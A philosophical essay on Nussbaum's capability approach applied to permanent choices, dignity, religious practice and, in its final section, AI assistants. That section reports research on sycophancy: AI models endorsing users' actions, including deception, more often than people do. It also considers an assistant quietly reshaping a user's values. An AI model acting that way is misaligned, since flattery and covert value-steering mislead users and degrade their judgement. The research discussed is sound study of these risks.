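A person who doesn't vote this year can vote at the next election. In 2000, Nussbaum was more worried about adults who, apparently without coercion, want to give up a major capability permanently. Her examples included voluntary slavery, unregulated sterilisation, suicide among depressed people and female genital cutting. She thought governments would often be justified in stepping in.

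Begon objects that Nussbaum lets people give up capabilities for purposes Nussbaum approves of, such as doing a job that ruins their health or having children, which leaves parents little time to play. Begon suspects that Nussbaum objects to what people want, not to the permanent loss. Begon thinks the state should ask only whether the choice is voluntary. A woman who has herself sterilised at 20 may regret it at 35, but Begon thinks reproductive choice has to include the option of never having children.

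She is right that permanence can't be enough to justify a ban. Becoming a parent is permanent, and so is waiting until it is too late. But permanence does matter when officials are unsure whether a choice is voluntary, as they usually are. Let p be the probability that it is not, L the harm of letting an involuntary choice go ahead, and W the wrong done by blocking a voluntary one. Blocking it is the lesser evil when:

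p × L > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + L)

If L and W are equal, officials should block the choice only when it is more likely than not to be involuntary. If the loss is permanent and L is nine times W, a 10% chance is enough. No one can really measure L or W, but the formula shows how permanence matters. It raises L, which lowers the amount of doubt needed to justify stopping someone, but it gives no reason to stop a choice that is certainly voluntary.

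### Genital cutting, vows and blood

Cutting a woman's genitals can permanently remove much of her capacity for sexual pleasure, and families often press for it. In Britain, the Female Genital Mutilation Act of 2003 covers adult women as well as girls. Surgeons may operate if a woman's physical or mental health requires it, but a belief that custom or ritual requires it doesn't count as a health reason. American federal law protects only girls under 18.

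Begon thinks that few women would choose cutting with full information and no pressure, though some might for religious reasons. She would accept a complete ban if it were too difficult to make sure that choices were voluntary. This is a reasonable defence of the British law, and W is lower than it might be because the state can punish the cutter without punishing the woman. But private clinics in Britain sell cosmetic surgery that reduces the labia, which is also permanent, and some of their patients are under pressure from partners or pornography. If the law's only aim were to ensure voluntary choice, it would require equally careful checks on the consent of both groups of women. It would also treat a ritual nick that removes no tissue more leniently, because the woman gives up hardly any capability, unless allowing it made worse cutting harder to prevent.

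Monastic vows are permanent in a different sense, because a nun can promise to stay for life but no court in a liberal state will send her back if she leaves. In France, the state recognised solemn vows until 1790, and people who took them lost their property and their right to inherit, as if they had died. The church still treats a nun's perpetual vows as binding, though it can release her. Because she can leave, L is low, and a state has no good reason to interfere unless someone forced her.

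Some of the losses are harder to undo. Canon law requires members of certain orders to give away everything they own before their final vows, if possible in a form that civil law recognises. A woman who leaves at 55 may have no savings, no career and no claim on the order for her years of work, though the order should treat her fairly. The state can reduce this problem without interfering with the vow. Since 1972, for example, American religious orders have been able to opt into Social Security, the public pension system, on behalf of members who have taken a vow of poverty.

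Courts generally respect an adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when it may lead to death. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a woman had arrived at an Ontario hospital unconscious after a car accident, carrying a card that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and stated that she refused blood. The doctor transfused her, probably saving her life, and was ordered to pay her 20,000 dollars. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Witness whom doctors had transfused during emergency surgery although she had refused in writing. A duty judge had authorised the treatment without knowing the full facts.

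In 1992 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of T, a pregnant woman of 20 who had been injured in a car accident. She was not a Jehovah's Witness, but her mother was, and T refused blood after spending time alone with her. The court held that an adult may refuse treatment for any reason or for none, but it found that T's illness and her mother's influence had undermined her refusal, and that the doctors had been right to transfuse her. Whether the refusal was voluntary can explain why the courts treated T and Mrs Malette differently, but permanence can't, since both women faced death.

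Doctors can override a woman's refusal of blood only by putting a needle into her against her will, which makes W very high. This helps to explain why the law respects a choice to die without a transfusion but not a choice to have one's genitals cut or to become a slave. The cutter and the slave owner need the law's permission to do something to another person, whereas the patient only asks doctors not to give her blood.

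### The Jain fast to death

Santhara, also called sallekhana, is a Jain vow to fast until death. It raises all of these questions because it is religious, it ends in death, and nobody else has to act. In 2006 Bimla Devi Bansali, a 60-year-old Jain woman in Jaipur with terminal cancer of the brain and liver, took the vow and died after fasting for 13 days. According to The News Minute's *Rajasthan HC declares Jain fast-unto death practice illegal*, a lawyer named Nikhil Soni petitioned the Rajasthan High Court that year to treat the practice as suicide.

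The court agreed with him on 10 August 2015. According to Manupatra's summary, *Nikhil Soni v. Union of India and Ors* (2015), the constitutional right to life did not cover the fast, and freedom of religion did not protect it because it was not an essential religious practice. People who fasted could face prosecution for attempted suicide, and those who helped them for abetting it. The state government had supported the practice in court.

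Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Santhara* criticises the court for using a test that makes judges decide what a religion requires. Nussbaum's approach would give a further reason to drop that test. It treats religious freedom as belonging to each person, so what matters is whether Bimla Devi chose the fast, even if most Jains never take it and their scriptures don't demand it.

Nussbaum also thinks that protecting a central capability can justify a burden on religion, and life is the first capability on her list. She describes it as being able to avoid dying prematurely, or before one's life is so reduced that it is not worth living. Someone with weeks to live gives up much less of this capability than a healthy person of 40. Her list therefore gives a government a strong reason to look closely at a healthy person's vow, but a weak reason to prevent a dying person's vow.

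The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 31 August 2015 and agreed to hear the appeals, as Business Standard's *SC stays Rajasthan HC decision declaring 'santhara' as illegal* reported. JURIST's *India top court stays order banning extreme religious fasting* (2015) predicted that a decision would take several years, and the court still appears not to have made one. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court accepted in 2018 that a competent adult may refuse life-sustaining treatment, and India's new penal code dropped the general offence of attempted suicide in 2024. Abetting suicide is still a crime, so a final ruling against the fast would now mainly threaten the families and monks who assist.

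Jains still take the vow openly. A monk named Shrutasagara began his fast in the Sangli district of Maharashtra on 4 June 2026, and Ramakrishnan's *Jain Monk Kshapakraj Munishri Shrutasagarji Maharaj Begins 'Yam Sallekhana'* reports that thousands of devotees came to see it. He died at 80. Ramakrishnan's *From Engineer To Ascetic* describes him as a former engineer and entrepreneur who became a monk in 2019, a background that probably gave him better access than most people have to other ways of living.

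A few weeks later, the police treated another fasting man very differently. *Sonam Wangchuk Protest* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officers in Delhi forcibly moved the Ladakhi activist Sonam Wangchuk to a hospital on the twentieth day of his hunger strike over leaked exam papers. His fast was voluntary too, and he could have ended it more easily than the monk, who had vowed to die. If such cases depended on whether a fast was voluntary or reversible, the police would have had less reason to stop Wangchuk than to stop the monk. One difference is that a hunger striker usually wants to live and to win, so moving him to a hospital might be consistent with what he wants, provided that doctors don't feed him against his will. But a government also has an interest in ending a protest against itself, which is a reason to distrust its concern for the protester's health.

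Because the fast is slow, officials have an advantage they lack with most permanent choices. A person who takes the vow has days or weeks to change her mind, so someone can ask her again. But illness can affect her judgment, as it may have for Bimla Devi, whose cancer had reached her brain. An old person may feel that she is a burden to her family, and even a monk might find it hard to ask for food in front of thousands of admirers. Near the end, a person may ask for water when she is confused, and those around her must decide whether she has changed her mind.

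A law could deal with much of this without banning the vow. It could limit the practice to adults who understand it. According to LiveLaw's *MP High Court Issues Notice On PIL Over Minor's Death*, even the petitioner who went to court after Viyana Jain's death accepts the fast for such adults. The law could also require a doctor from outside the community to speak to the person alone, treat any depression or pain, and return every few days, with food and water always within reach. Anyone who asked to eat would be fed, whatever she had vowed. While the appeals are pending, the fast is neither banned nor regulated, and no official is responsible for asking the person whether she wants to continue.

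## May people decline to be treated with dignity?

Nussbaum's approach lets adults turn down food, the vote and medical treatment. The one exception she still made in 2011 was respectful treatment by the government.

### Nussbaum's penny

Nussbaum imagines that the US government gives every citizen a penny. Citizens can pay it back for respectful treatment, but if they keep it, the government humiliates them. She finds this unacceptable because her whole list of capabilities is based on the ideas of dignity and respect.

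The example is awkward for a theory about opportunities, because everyone can afford a penny. Each citizen has this capability set:

{(respected, no penny), (humiliated, one penny)}

This government gave its citizens the opportunity to be respected, yet it plainly wronged them. The usual rule that a government need only secure capabilities, not functionings, must therefore fail here.

The comparison with fasting fails because declining respect requires an official to mistreat someone. When a woman fasts, the canteen stays open and nobody does anything to her. When a citizen keeps the penny he could have paid for respectful treatment, an official has to mock him or make him crawl to the counter. The state can provide a meal and let a person leave it uneaten, but respect limits how officials may behave, whatever they are providing.

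Charging people for respect is part of what is wrong with the scheme, since it also insults those who pay, but the scheme would still be wrong without the charge. Suppose officials respected everyone by default and a citizen could sign a form asking them to humiliate him. An official who complied would still be treating him as an inferior, and signing the form does not make him one.

People can still decide how others show them respect. A man may ask a clerk to use his first name, and a patient may agree to an examination that would be degrading without her consent. Consent changes what these acts mean, but it can't do so when the purpose of an act is to degrade.

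This exception burdens abstainers very little, because they don't have to do anything to receive respect. A hermit can ignore a polite letter from the tax office. Ascetics who want contempt have the best grounds for complaint. The Malamatiyya, Muslim mystics in ninth-century Persia, hid their piety and invited blame to overcome their pride. Holy fools in Byzantium and Russia pretended to be mad and let people abuse them. A modern holy fool could still seek insults from passers-by, but he has no claim to insults from public officials.

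### Three things called dignity

People use the word "dignity" for at least three things that the penny example can easily run together:

- **Official respect** is how the state treats people.
- **The social conditions of self-respect** are the laws and customs that let people live as equals, such as protection from discrimination. Nussbaum's list names these under affiliation.
- **Self-respect** is how people think of themselves and treat themselves.

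In *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, Formosa and Mackenzie also distinguish status dignity from achievement dignity. Status dignity is a standing that a person either has or lacks, while achievement dignity belongs to what she does or the state she is in, and comes in degrees. Someone who loses her temper and abuses a stranger in public loses some achievement dignity but none of her status dignity. Formosa and Mackenzie think that Nussbaum moves between the two without separating them.

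The state owes people respect because of their status dignity, so it owes a man who grovels as much respect as anyone else. An official who says the man has "lost his dignity" can only mean his achievement dignity, and has not yet given a reason to interfere with him.

With a change, the penny example can test the other two meanings. Suppose citizens who keep the penny lose the protection of discrimination law. This is also unjust, partly because employers could require applicants to keep their pennies, and soon nobody who needed a job would be protected. Track (2025), in *In Defense of Human Dignity in the Capabilities Approach*, makes the wider point that citizens cannot sell any of the threshold capabilities to the government. But a woman who has legal protection may decide not to sue an employer who rejects her because of her faith. So the usual rule, that the state must secure a capability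 but each person may leave it unused, also applies to the social conditions of self-respect.

Now suppose that everyone treats a man properly, but he spends his evenings telling his friends that he is worthless. The original example was shocking because the government took part in it. No official has done anything to this man, so the example gives no reason to stop him.

Nussbaum has not always kept to this limit. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argued that governments should aim at actual functioning for "self-respect and dignity itself", and used the same example as support. The example can justify only respectful treatment, not self-respect, and her 2011 version mentions only respectful treatment.

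### Servility

The American philosopher Thomas Hill uses several characters to illustrate a lack of self-respect in his well-known essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). One is a Black man who steps aside for white men and does not complain when less qualified white men take his job. Another thinks his failures have earned him other people's contempt. A third, the Deferential Wife, wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to whichever city suits his career, and hardly forms interests of her own. She agrees that women are as able as men, but thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

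Hill argues that these people are servile because they don't understand their own moral rights, or don't value them properly. Behaviour alone doesn't show this, since a Black man who bowed to white men so that the Ku Klux Klan would not kill his children might have understood his rights perfectly well.

Hill also suggests, following Kant, that nobody can give up the right to a certain minimum of respect. This supports Nussbaum's view of the penny, since the citizen's consent would not release the official from his duty. But Hill is writing about what people owe themselves. One can accept that servility is a moral fault and still deny that a government should correct it, as most people do with vanity or ingratitude.

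Claassen reads Nussbaum as willing to go further and let governments sometimes stop people from abasing themselves. Her 2006 remark about self-respect and her willingness in 2000 to promote dignity as a functioning give his reading some support. Her later book counts against it, because she says there that each person is worthy of equal respect "even if people don't always take that view about themselves". On this view, governments should respect people who think little of themselves, but those people need not change their minds.

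The narrower position is also better, because compulsion is a poor way to produce self-respect. A government could forbid the Deferential Wife to ask her husband what to wear, but obeying the government instead would not teach her to value her own judgment.

### Manuel Wackenheim's job

In a French case, the state enforced dignity against the wishes of the person it meant to protect. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began working at "dwarf tossing" events in 1991. He wore protective gear, and customers at a discotheque threw him a short distance onto an air bed. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these events.

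A local court annulled the ban, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, restored it. It held that the attraction was an affront to human dignity and that dignity is part of public order, so a mayor could ban the event without a particular local reason. The company stopped holding the events, and Wackenheim lost his work. He told the committee that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France, and that dignity consists in having a job.

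In 2002 the committee decided only the discrimination complaint and found no violation. It reasoned that the ban covered only people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that dignity was a legitimate part of public order.

Inter Gentes' *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a conflict between dignity and agency. Wackenheim, however, thought the ban itself offended his dignity. The three meanings of dignity help locate the disagreement. Officials had not humiliated him by allowing the show, so official respect was not at stake until the state intervened. There is also no sign that he misunderstood his rights, which he defended for more than a decade.

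The best argument for the ban is that it protects the social conditions of other people's self-respect, because crowds who pay to throw one man may become readier to treat others like him as objects. Members of Little People of America, an organisation of people with dwarfism, campaigned for Florida's 1989 ban on such contests in bars. In 2011 a stranger in Somerset picked up Martin Henderson, an English actor with dwarfism, and threw him to the ground, injuring him badly. Henderson thought the man might have got the idea from news of a contest that England rugby players had attended. One attack can't show that the contests cause violence, but if they did, that harm would justify a ban.

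The French government came close to this argument when it said that Wackenheim's financial interests should not prevail over his community. But the Council of State's ruling did not require a mayor to show that anyone else had suffered.

Even a justified ban would have left the state owing Wackenheim something. Before it, he had two options:

{(thrown, paid), (not thrown, unemployed)}

The ban stopped him from being thrown but left him unemployed. Throughout, he lacked the option of paid work that didn't involve being thrown, and Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek work on equal terms with others. A government that cared about his dignity could have started by helping him find another job. If he had still preferred to be thrown, nobody could have attributed his choice to a lack of alternatives.

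### Face veils

In 2010 France banned people from concealing their faces in public. In its memorandum to Parliament, the government stated that the full-face veil violated the dignity of the person even when a woman wore it voluntarily. It also cited Council of State rulings that allowed bans on consensual practices to protect dignity, the reasoning that had ended Wackenheim's career.

A French Muslim born in 1990 challenged the law on the day it took effect. She said that nobody in her family had pressed her to cover her face, that she did so when her spiritual feelings moved her to, and that she was willing to uncover it for identity checks. The government replied that veiled women were "effaced" from public space, and that this was dehumanising whether or not they wanted it.

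In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that respect for dignity could not justify a blanket ban on face veils in public, and that the veil expressed a cultural identity which contributes to pluralism. It also held that a state may forbid anyone to force women to cover their faces, but may not use gender equality to ban a practice that women themselves defend. Public safety did not justify the ban either, since the police could ask women to show their faces where there was a real risk.

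The court nevertheless upheld the law by fifteen votes to two, on the ground of "living together". It accepted that the face is important in social life, and that France could protect other people's interest in a public space where open contact is possible. Smyth (2026), in *Muslim women empowered or 'effaced'?*, argues that this is inconsistent, because the court first recognised the applicant as making a free choice and then upheld a law that treats women like her as oppressed.

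"Living together" is at least a different kind of reason, because it concerns other people rather than the woman's own dignity. Like the argument for compulsory jury service, it depends on how many people take part. But only about 1,900 women in France wore the full-face veil in 2009, roughly one person in 34,000, which was too few to threaten ordinary conversation. The two dissenting judges added that people have no right to make contact with others against their will, and that skiers and carnival-goers also cover their faces. Their argument seems stronger.

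In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which had ruled against Wackenheim, upheld the complaints of two women whom French courts had fined for wearing the veil. It found that the ban violated their religious freedom and discriminated against them, but France has kept the law.

Evidence about the women themselves is limited. Researchers interviewed 32 women in France and 27 in Belgium who wore or had worn the veil, and found that they generally did so by choice, some against their families' wishes. The French government objected that the researchers had recruited participants through other participants, which tends to select people who think alike. The criticism is fair, but the studies still show that some women choose the veil, and the government's argument from dignity applied to them too.

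The law also punishes anyone who forces another person to cover her face, and this provision fits Nussbaum's view best. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *SAS v France* reports only one conviction under it, while the penalties for covering one's own face fell overwhelmingly on women. The state therefore mostly punished the people it had said were victims, though one conviction doesn't show that coercion is rare, because coercion within a family is hard to prove.

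### More bans since 2014

When the court ruled, only France and Belgium had a general ban on face coverings. Austria introduced one in 2017, Denmark in 2018 and Switzerland in 2025, while the Netherlands has banned them since 2019 in places such as schools, hospitals and public transport. Portugal followed in August 2026. Euronews' *Burka-Gesetz* (2026) quotes the argument that the face is central to a person's identity, which is close to the French claim about effacement. In October 2026 the European Parliament backed national bans by a clear majority, according to Heute's *Klare Mehrheit* (2026).

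As these laws spread, the European court becomes less likely to overturn one, because it gives governments more freedom where European countries disagree. But the number of countries that ban the veil has no bearing on whether wearing one deprives a woman of her dignity. Unlike the Austrian rule about girls' headscarves, these bans also apply to adults, so governments cannot justify them by a child's immaturity.

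### Humility and deference

Religious people often humble themselves in ways that an outsider could mistake for servility. A Muslim puts her forehead on the ground to pray, and a Catholic nun may lie face down on the church floor when she takes her final vows. Both do this before God, and neither has to think that she ranks below her neighbours.

Deference to other people is harder to judge. A woman who lets her husband make the family's decisions because her church teaches it may look just like Hill's Deferential Wife. She may believe that she and her husband have equal worth and different duties, and know that she could refuse. Or she may never have considered that her own wishes count. To apply Hill's test, an official would have to question her about her faith and marriage to learn what she thinks about her rights. The official could more easily find out whether she has her own money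 and what would happen to her if she said no. Both bear on the social conditions of self-respect, which the state is responsible for securing.

A ritual in the southern Indian state of Karnataka tests this approach. Worshippers rolled on the ground over leaves holding the leftovers of a meal eaten by Brahmins, the highest caste, believing that this cured skin diseases. Some members of a local tribal community defended the ritual as their own tradition. A state law passed in 2017 prohibits helping anyone do this in public or religious places and treats such practices as violations of human dignity.

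The law is easier to defend than a ban on veils because it targets the organisers rather than the worshippers, and because the ritual publicly ranks people by caste, which affects even those who take no part. The state government also administers the temple that was the best-known site. Offering people the chance to roll in Brahmins' leftovers there is uncomfortably close to what Nussbaum's government does with its pennies, and the state should refuse to take part however sincerely the worshippers ask. It would have much less reason to stop someone who did the same thing privately, as a penance she had chosen.

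### What a government may conclude

A government that accepts Nussbaum's exception has to respect people who have not asked for respect, and even people who ask for the opposite. It should also repeal laws that rank its citizens, and it should punish people who force others into degrading acts. If officials suspect that someone defers to others out of fear, they can speak to her alone and offer her help.

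Governments may not conclude that a practice is degrading because most voters dislike how it looks, or that a woman doesn't know her rights because she defers to others. A government's duty not to humiliate people does not give it the power to stop them from humbling themselves, just as its duty not to starve people does not give it the power to make them eat.

Enforcing self-respect can also lead officials to violate their own duty to treat people with dignity. In August 2016 several French seaside towns banned swimwear that covered the body, mostly in the name of public order and secularism. Photographs from Nice showed armed police officers standing over a woman on the beach while she took off her long-sleeved top. Days later the Council of State, which had once upheld a ban on Wackenheim's work to protect his dignity, suspended one of the towns' bans as a serious and clearly illegal violation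 of basic freedoms.

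## Should AI systems widen people's options or steer them towards good outcomes?

Companies that build AI systems for the general public face much the same choice as governments between widening people's options and steering them. More than a billion people use AI systems each month, and many ask for advice about their health, their families or their faith. Nussbaum wrote her argument for states, and not all of it applies to these companies, since the law doesn't punish people for ignoring a chatbot. A church may build an assistant that urges its members to fast, just as a priest may urge them. But the users of an assistant for the general public disagree about how to live, and the company behind it can influence far more of them than any priest could.

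### When an AI system helps someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the work of Sen and Nussbaum to define when an AI system helps a person. They describe her situation with three sets:

- Q is her capability set.
- Q* contains the combinations in Q that keep her at or above the threshold of every central capability.
- M contains the combinations in Q that are best by her own considered values. A combination belongs in M if no alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others.

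The set M can contain several lives, because London and Heidari do not assume that a person can weigh her career against her family on a single scale.

In Sen's example of a person who fasts, Q contains the four combinations of being nourished or undernourished and praying or not praying, and Q* contains the two in which she is nourished. M may contain only (undernourished, prays), which is not in Q*. London and Heidari consider it a strength of their model that it can represent such a person. Society owes her at least one option in Q*, but she does not have to choose one.

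An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. It leaves something in Q*.
2. For every life in M, it leaves her a life that is at least as good by her own values.

Suppose an automated ordering system replaces a town canteen's menu, which included kosher meals, with one ordinary lunch. If officials look only at nutrition, an observant Jew still has something in Q*, because he could eat the lunch. But the system fails the second condition, because it removes the life he valued most, (nourished, keeps the law), and offers nothing as good in its place.

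A system that meets both conditions may still do little for anyone. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds something a person can do, such as playing music without picking up a phone. Assistance has to move a person towards or above a threshold, or improve the lives in M. One of their examples is a system that helps an older person in early cognitive decline plan meals and shop within a budget, so that he can stay independent.

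### When help becomes paternalism, coercion or domination

London and Heidari adapt an example of justified paternalism from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one, distracted, steps onto the wrong train. The other drags him off. This is justified because his friend knows what he would choose, he is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being dragged off is less bad for him than taking the wrong train would be.

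A chatbot can rarely meet the third requirement, because it can nearly always tell the user what she has missed, but a car that brakes when its driver is distracted can meet it. London and Heidari think that justified cases are rare and warn against designing AI systems to act paternalistically, since the systems will often misjudge what a person values. The examples they favour are restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages while drunk.

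Their other example involves an older woman whose son installs a device that monitors her at home. If she values privacy above safety, the son is acting on his own idea of her good, and his paternalism is unjustified. If he gets her to accept the device by threatening to withdraw his help, he coerces her, and if he hides how much it records, he deceives her. A company that pushed the device on her to profit from her data would be exploiting her. All of these are cases of domination, which means having enough power over someone to make her do what one wants, whatever she values.

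The model assumes that a person's values stay fixed, which is a serious limitation for assistants that people talk to every day. An assistant might gradually persuade a woman to care less about her faith and then serve her new values perfectly. By the model's standard, this would count as helping her, just as the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh would have counted as content in a survey.

### What designers assume about their users

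Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the difference between fasting and starving to explain why designers should look at capabilities as well as outcomes. They ask designers to consider which conversion factors a person needs to benefit from a system, and how the system accounts for them. An algorithm that many American hospitals used rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it treated health care spending as a sign of need, which works only for people who can get care.

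Ratti and Graves apply their questions to an imagined company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select them from medical records. They note that some patients may have no freezer or microwave, and that adults generally decide for themselves what to eat. Missing test results might mean that a patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, or was carefully monitoring herself at home. Like poverty researchers, the designers have to distinguish what people cannot do from what they do not want to do. In the proposed audit, ethicists or social scientists would look for assumptions about patients' circumstances and choices and discuss them with the developers. A good auditor would also ask whether a diabetic patient who fasts during Ramadan could have her meal in the evening.

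### Measuring options in bits

Computer scientists have their own way of aiming at options rather than outcomes. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the greatest influence its actions could have on what happens next:

E = the highest I(A; S′) over all the ways of choosing A

A stands for the agent's actions and S′ for the states of the world that follow. I is their mutual information, the number of bits someone would learn about the states by seeing the actions. When each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

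The fasting person can bring about four combinations of nourishment and prayer, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. The starving person can bring about only two, which gives 1 bit. Empowerment therefore distinguishes them without any information about what either wants, which the best-element rule could not do.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (*AvE*, 2020) proposed that an assistant should try to increase the user's empowerment, because it is hard to work out which of many goals a person has. They tested this with people doing a simulated remote-control steering task.

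Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They trained an assistant that suggests code to programmers. They cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of each one was. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the program could go several ways, leaving the decision to the programmer. They then ran simulations on 554 problems, with an AI model playing the programmer. In their best-known test case, an assistant built on a small Llama model more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative.

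Eighteen people then tried the assistant and an untrained model that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would enjoy using it more | 14 people | 4 people |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
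| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The participants clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. The study cannshow whether they liked making the decisions themselves or just liked short suggestions, and it did not test whether they became better programmers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer to testing this, since one of its tests is whether a chatbot will guide a student without giving away the answer.

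Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to assistants that take predictable actions on a person's behalf. That is riskier outside programming, because which actions seem predictable depends on whose behaviour the system has learned from. If most people order lunch at noon, an assistant might order it for a Muslim user during Ramadan. The method protects her choice only if the system treats ordering lunch as a choice for her to make.

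### Why reachable states are not valuable options

Measuring empowerment by counting the results a person can bring about treats all those results alike. Before the canteen sold kosher meals, the observant Jew had three options. Adding a kosher meal would give him four options, or 2 bits of empowerment, while adding five non-kosher dishes would give him eight, or 3 bits. An assistant that maximised his empowerment would therefore add the five dishes, and he would still be unable to eat there in keeping with Jewish law.

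Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that information-theoretic empowerment can, on any scale, be higher when an assistant makes all of a person's goals impossible. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three turns. If an assistant blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven irrelevant switches, she can flip one switch or none on each turn, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant freezes the switches and opens the way to her goals, she can reach one of the four on any of the three turns, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

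They contrast empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and a colleague, Potham, had proposed. It starts from a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, and her power is:

log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over the list, with ζ greater than 1

The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable opportunities. If ζ is 2, someone who is certain to reach either of two goals scores log₂ 2 = 1, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals scores log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0. The woman with the irrelevant switches gets the lowest possible score, because every C(g) is zero.

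This is much closer to what Sen and Nussbaum mean by a capability. It measures what a person could achieve if she tried, rather than what she is trying to achieve. But somebody again has to decide which goals go on the list, and might leave out "owning a violin". Like a questionnaire that asks about jobs and child care separately, the measure will also miss conflicts between goals unless the list includes combinations of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not recommend any of these measures as a safe objective by itself, and they are studying how an AI system could exploit the choice of list.

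Other problems arise even if the options are good. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the usual measure of empowerment doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning and offers no way to combine the empowerment of several people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant trained to widen one person's options can narrow a bystander's. For example, a husband whose assistant manages the family's money and travel may gain options that his wife loses. This kind of inequality is why Nussbaum looks at each member of a household.

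Maximising people's options can also steer them. A woman on a long fast can do less for a while, and a nun who gives away her property will have fewer options later in life. An assistant that tried to keep as many options open as possible would discourage both choices. Nussbaum's threshold avoids this problem because it requires only that people have certain opportunities, not that they have as many as possible or preserve them all.

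### Training for flourishing

Some researchers think that AI systems should aim at good lives directly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that most AI safety work tries only to prevent harm, and that AI systems should also actively support human flourishing. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but people may prefer flattery over truth, or a quick answer over real understanding.

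*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that data on people's preferences leave out the reasons for them. If someone puts her career before her relationships, a record of her preferences looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. The paper calls for AI systems to represent these reasons without favouring any particular view of how to live.

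Laukkonen and colleagues accept that their programme could become paternalistic, especially if a system has hidden values and nudges people towards them. They respond that users and communities should decide what the system aims at. One user may want a system that just follows instructions, and another may authorise it to hold her to her long-term goals. They compare this to consulting a doctor, who knows more than the patient but leaves the decision to her. They don't settle when a system may resist what a user says she wants, or who has the standing to define flourishing.

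This answer works better for individuals than for communities. If a religious community sets the aims of its members' assistant, a young woman who asks about leaving may get the answer the community prefers. Abir, in Cairo, kept going to her lessons although her husband objected. An assistant that followed her household's aims could have worked against her. On Nussbaum's view, each member would need to be able to choose a different assistant.

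Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, make the more limited proposal that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for its long-term effects, such as whether users later regret what they did. A user could choose between a concierge, which does what she asks, a collaborator, which thinks with her, and a coach, which challenges her. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the user chooses the mode, sees brief reasons for any pushback, and can override it or switch modes. They concede that these safeguards do not remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels also influence people.

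Their proposal fits the capability approach quite well. A company that offers a coach without imposing one gives users an opportunity and lets them decide whether to be steered. The proposal is less useful to someone who wants a coach because she does not trust herself, as she can still switch the coach off in a moment of weakness.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Offering a choice of modes does not help much if the assistant has already influenced what the user thinks. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of influence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (preprint 2025, published in *Science* in 2026). They reported in the preprint that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

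The preprint also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, who received either flattering or less flattering answers about a conflict between people. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who received the flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

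The participants preferred the assistant that made their judgement worse, which is a problem for the view that users' choices should settle how an assistant behaves. The experiments measured what people intended just after a conversation, not what they did months later. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study by Lennart Luettgau and others, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their well-being does not improve.

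The problem with flattery gives an assistant a reason to be honest, but not a reason to push people towards a better life. Honesty widens people's real options, because a person who hears only that she is right does not learn that she could apologise.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses the document in training and that the document's content directly shapes how Claude behaves. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it, Claude should weigh that person's welfare against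 their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

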